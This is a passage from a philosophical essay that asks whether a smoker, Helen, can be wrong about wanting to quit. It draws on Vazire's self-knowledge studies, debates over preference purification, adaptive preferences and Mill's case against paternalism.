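Helen may wish she were already a non-smoker and still prefer smoking to quitting, because quitting means weeks of misery and then a life without cigarettes. In that case "I don't want to quit" is true, though "I'm happy as a smoker" would be false. If she tells a doctor that she would love to wake up free of the habit, that doesn't show she is wrong about not wanting to quit.

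### The same answer every year

Suppose the doctor has asked Helen the same question every year for eleven years, and she has always given the same answer. If she had said yes one week and no the next, the doctor would have had good reason to doubt at least one of her answers. Her consistency removes that reason, but she could still be wrong every time, like bathroom scales that always read four kilos light. If she is repeating an opinion she formed long ago, her consistency is little further evidence that she is right.

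Some invented figures show how repeated answers differ from agreement between separate pieces of evidence. The doctor at first thinks it equally likely that Helen would rather smoke and that she would rather stop. He also thinks she is twice as likely to say she doesn't want to quit if that is true as if it is false. Her first answer should then raise his confidence that she would rather smoke from 50 to 67 per cent. If her next ten answers only repeat the opinion behind the first, his confidence should stay at 67 per cent. But if he had four separate pieces of evidence instead, each twice as likely if she would rather smoke than if she would rather stop, the odds would double four times, to 16 to 1, and his confidence would reach about 94 per cent.

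| Evidence | What would support Helen's answer | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Her feelings | She feels no envy when a friend stops smoking | She expects the friend to start again |
| A choice made without pressure | With nobody watching and no craving, she turns down a free course | She thinks she would fail |
| Later endorsement | She stops for three months after an operation and is sorry she did | The three months changed what she wants |
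| An informed outsider's predictions | Her husband predicts that she will start again, and she does | Craving brought her back against her wishes |

In practice the figure would be lower than 94 per cent, because some of this evidence has common causes. Fear of failing could make Helen both refuse the course and tell the doctor that she doesn't want to quit, so the two together might be little more informative than either alone. The doctor would learn more from evidence that fear can't explain. For example, if Helen said she would refuse even a pill that ended the habit overnight, neither fear of failure nor dread of withdrawal would explain her answer.

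### When friends judge better

Psychologists have measured how well people like Helen's husband know someone, though they have mostly asked about personality. Simine Vazire proposed that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, and that others judge them better on traits that are very desirable or undesirable, such as intelligence, where people have most at stake in what they believe about themselves. Vazire tested this in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) by having 165 people rate their own personalities and having four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them.

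Vazire needed a measure of what people were really like that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay by Vazire with replies from other researchers, describes how she got one for anxiety. Participants gave a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders watched the videos for nervous movements of the hands and mouth. People rated their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. Friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity, and there was no difference for talkativeness and assertiveness.

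The friends rated people more generously than people rated themselves, but the friends were still more accurate because the people they rated highest tended to score highest. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire says that people's views of their own intelligence and attractiveness had almost no relationship to reality, since some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves.

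Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, compared people's ratings of their own everyday behaviour with ratings by their friends and families. They checked both against sound from a recorder that participants wore for four days and that switched on at intervals. The two sets of ratings were about equally accurate overall, but people were better than their friends and families at judging how much they argued and worse at judging how often they went to class. A W. W. Norton psychology textbook, *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, describes a 1996 study in which acquaintances predicted people's behaviour better than the people themselves did in nearly every comparison, including talkativeness and assertiveness.

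Schwitzgebel, one of those who replied to Vazire's essay, suspects that even her results for anxiety overstate how well people know themselves. Her participants described themselves before they gave the speech. Someone who had just called herself anxious might have tried less hard to hide her nerves, which would have made her description look accurate. He concedes that reversing the order would be no better, because people could then base their descriptions on how the speech had gone.

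Vazire's model has conflicting implications for values. What a person wants is hard for others to observe, which gives the person an advantage in judging it, and Vazire thinks that people typically know their own hopes, fears and preferences best. But many values are flattering or shameful to hold. In her reply to the commenters in the National Humanities Center essay, she says that self-knowledge suffers when a trait is both internal and evaluative, and that very close others are then probably the best judges. If that holds for values, Schwitzgebel's wife may know better than he does whether he values his family over his work, though not whether he wants vanilla this evening.

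These results may not extend to preferences. A coder can look for nervous hands, but there is no agreed measure of what Helen values against which to score both her and her husband. Also, the friends in Vazire's study could tell which people were cleverer than others, but a preference ranks one person's options, and someone can be good at comparing people without being good at judging how one person ranks her options. Helen's husband may know that she is fonder of smoking than most smokers are, and still not know whether she would choose it over ten more years with her grandchildren.

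Another commenter, Brittany Solomon, asked whether close friends and relatives know better than we do which job or partner would suit us. She called it an open question, and Vazire replied that the two of them were planning a study of people entering relationships. In the choice experiments described earlier, people knew their own weights better than observers did, but those observers were strangers.

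The philosopher John Doris raised a more general worry that if people sometimes know themselves and sometimes don't, and can't tell which, they should doubt themselves everywhere. Vazire replied that her student Erika Carlson had found that people's confidence in their judgments about themselves loosely tracked their accuracy. That is somewhat reassuring about personality. But Morris and colleagues found that, for choices of homes and films, people who believed they had more insight into themselves were not reliably more accurate, so Helen's doctor shouldn't make much of how certain she sounds.

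### From "she could be wrong" to "I know better"

Helen can be wrong about whether she wants to quit smoking, but that isn't evidence that her doctor, who has seen hundreds of smokers, can judge it accurately. He would need some other reason to go by his own view of what she wants.

Suppose that 70 of a hundred patients like Helen are right about whether they want to quit, and that their doctor is right about 60 of them, with errors independent of theirs. He and his patients will disagree in 46 cases, and the patient will be right in 28 of these and the doctor in 18. If he overruled every patient who disagreed with him, he would usually be replacing a true belief with a false one, even though 30 of them are wrong about themselves. If he were right about 80 patients, they would disagree in 38 cases and he would be right in 24. So whether overruling them would usually correct a mistake depends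 on how often he is right, and he can't find that out by pointing to Helen's mistakes.

His estimate deserves the same scrutiny as hers. He mostly meets smokers when they are ill and frightened, which is when they are most likely to say they want to stop. He also thinks that stopping would be good for her. Newman and colleagues found that people tend to credit others with a "true self" that wants what they themselves approve of, so he should be wary of concluding that Helen wants to stop deep down. Her husband knows her far better, but he hates the smell of smoke, so he also has a reason to want her to stop. Either man could test his view by writing down what he expects her to do and feel over the next year, and asking her to do the same. If his predictions are no more accurate than hers, he has no reason to prefer his view of her.

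Daniel Haybron, another philosopher who commented on Vazire's essay, thought that even governments might sometimes judge people's personalities more reliably than the people themselves. If a population contained many self-absorbed people who thought they were considerate, researchers could know this when most of its members didn't. That could be true, but the researchers would only know about people on average. Suppose a survey showed that six in ten smokers who had said they didn't want to quit were glad once they had. Helen should take the survey seriously. But four in ten were not glad, and she can't learn from the survey which group she would be in, though she might learn it from her memory of three spells without smoking.

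Even someone who does know better can often tell the person what they know instead of choosing for them. In the speed-dating study, a stranger's report made women's own forecasts more accurate. If the doctor knows how his former patients felt a year after stopping, he can tell Helen, and she can combine it with what only she knows. This may take time, since Vazire says that small doses of feedback have had little effect on people's views of themselves. But if Helen ignores good evidence, her belief becomes less reliable without making the doctor's any more reliable.

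### Choices that contradict each other

A doctor can at least ask Helen what she wants. Governments and shopkeepers have to arrange things for thousands of people at once, and economists have traditionally advised them to go by what people choose. This is hard to do when people's choices depend on details that don't seem to matter. In one well-known experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between the same mug and money valued it at $3.12. Valuing a mug twice as highly because you have just received it looks irrational, but as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

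In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that if customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter, the director can't avoid influencing them, so she may as well help them. They say the aim should be to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Since the customers' judgments change with the layout of the counter, Thaler and Sunstein need to say which judgments they mean. They appeal to the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

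Economists who use this standard have to work out what someone would have preferred without her errors. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They object that it assumes every person has an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, inside a shell of faulty human psychology. Nobody has explained what mental process would give this agent its preferences.

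They argue this with two imaginary people, Joe and SuperReasoner. Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has all of Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is in front, and if these facts don't settle which is worth more to him overall, he can follow it without breaking any rule of reasoning. So even with every error removed, there may be no single preference to find. If we insist that he rank cake and fruit once and for all, he will have to make up a ranking, and we would have no reason to attribute it to Joe.

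The objection is strongest where the reasons are evenly balanced. Infante and colleagues accept that a household which buys the same electricity on a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because it is safe to assume that people would rather pay less. If Helen smokes only because she believes that her brand is harmless, her doctor can correct the belief and see what she does, without having to imagine an inner Helen. It is harder to say what Helen would do with perfect self-control. She might not quit at all, but smoke one cigarette a day, after dinner, which the real Helen has never been able to do and may never have thought of wanting.

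Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by separating procedural rationality (roughly, how a person reasons) from structural rationality (roughly, whether her attitudes fit together). He argues that an account built on structural rationality doesn't need inner agents. This may well answer the charge of bad psychology, but it is less clear that it helps the cafeteria director, since Joe's attitudes would fit together whether he always preferred cake or always preferred fruit.

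In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to do without hidden preferences. Under their rule, one option counts as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. Where her choices conflict, the rule doesn't rank the options, and the planner must accept the ambiguity. They prove that this ranking is never circular, and that no other ranking can draw finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a person's choices.

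Suppose that on Sunday Helen would book a stop-smoking course for Friday, but that if she could choose afresh on Friday she would stay at home and smoke. The rule doesn't rank the course against the evening at home. Helen could say which of the two choices should count, but she would have to say so before Friday, when smoking is still in the future, as it was on Sunday. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a verdict made from a distance can't show whether choices made from a distance are better guides than choices made in the moment.

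They do allow the planner to leave out "suspect" choices, in which the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, step into the road and get hurt, but nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel also argue that repeated use of an addictive substance disrupts the brain's ability to forecast rewards when cues linked with the substance are present. If nicotine works like this and Helen would be choosing on Friday with an open packet in front of her, the planner could ignore that choice and use Sunday's instead. On this view, a mistake is a choice that was made in suspect conditions and that conflicts with the person's other choices.

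This has an advantage over purification, because nobody can say Helen is mistaken unless she has chosen differently herself in some other condition. If she picks cigarettes in every condition, including calm mornings with no packet in sight, the rule gives no grounds for correcting her. (People with severe dementia may have few choices that aren't suspect, and for them Bernheim and Rangel would look to the choices of similar people whose faculties are intact.) But a single conflicting choice is enough to leave two options unranked. A planner who wants more definite answers has to exclude more choices, and the answers then depend heavily on who decides which choices are suspect. Bernheim and Rangel want evidence for each exclusion, such as a simple test of whether the person had understood the facts.

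Their rule also doesn't settle whether Helen is right that she doesn't want to quit. They hold that choices should guide policy because they are choices, not because they reveal underlying preferences, so a planner could follow the rule without ever finding out whether she is right.

A paternalist who admits to being one may not need to find out either. Infante and colleagues mention a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child really wants the chocolate and isn't mistaken in wanting it. The parent acts for the child's health and doesn't pretend that the child secretly agrees. Similarly, if the doctor thinks Helen should stop smoking because it may kill her, he can say so. That is a better argument than any claim about what she truly wants, and it doesn't rely on the hidden "real" self that worried Berlin.

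### Wanting what one can get

Sometimes a person is right about what she wants, and we still hesitate to take that want at face value. In the fable of the fox and the grapes, the fox can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting their wants to what they can have. He contrasted these with preferences that people change deliberately, as a Stoic might by training himself to want less.

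Helen's three failures may have worked on her in the same way. Her statement to the doctor is false if she still longs to stop and has hidden this from herself, but true if the longing has gone. An adaptive preference is still a preference, so a person who reports one accurately has made no error about herself. We are troubled by how she came to have it. One could look for the effect by changing what is possible. If a treatment that nearly always worked came on the market and Helen's fondness for smoking vanished within a week, her earlier contentment probably owed a lot to her having given up hope. The contentment could still have been real while it lasted.

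The philosopher Serene Khader, who writes about women living in poverty, warns against reading too much into preferences like these. A woman who gives the best food to her husband and sons, and so seems to accept that she deserves less, may know that she needs more but have judged that a quarrel with the man who earns the money would hurt her more than going without. Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it hinders a person's flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. Outsiders can rarely tell from a distance which preferences fit that description, so she wants them to discuss it with the people concerned.

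In Helen's case, such a conversation might reveal a reason for her preference that nobody had thought to ask about. Suppose she works in a warehouse where smokers get a ten-minute break every two hours and everyone else works straight through. She would rather smoke than lose the only time she sits down all day. Her preference is a sensible response to a bad rule, and her employer could do more to change it than her doctor could, by giving everyone a break.

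### Whose decision it is

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that adults should be left to decide matters that mainly concern themselves, partly because even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He thought people who interfere have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and which they may misapply to her even if true. The survey of smokers gives a presumption of this kind.

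If people were entitled to decide for themselves only because they know themselves best, the decision would pass to someone else whenever he knew better. Vazire's results suggest that someone else could know better, most plausibly when a person has a strong motive not to see what she is like. Mill's argument from knowledge is still a good reason for a general policy of leaving people alone, because officials would have to pick out the exceptions and would often pick wrongly. It is a weaker reply to Helen's husband, who has been married to her for thirty years and has been right about her every time so far.

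Mill also thought that a person's own way of arranging her life is best for her partly because it is her own, and that people develop judgment only by using it. Neither reason depends on Helen being right about anything. The decision would be hers even if her husband could predict her feelings perfectly, just as Ruth could cancel her brother's coach tour even if he had guessed her tastes correctly.

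Mill's principle doesn't cover children or conduct that harms other people, so Helen's husband may reasonably insist that she smoke outside. Mill would also let a passer-by seize a man about to step on to an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Helen's case is different because there has been time to warn her, and her doctor has done so every year.

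Mill allowed other people to argue with someone and even plead with her, but not to force her for her own good. So the doctor can tell Helen that he thinks she is afraid of failing again. He can describe the course, mention the patches in the drawer if her husband has told him about them, and ask her once more in the autumn. If she still says no, he must let her go on smoking, even if he is still sure that she is wrong about herself.
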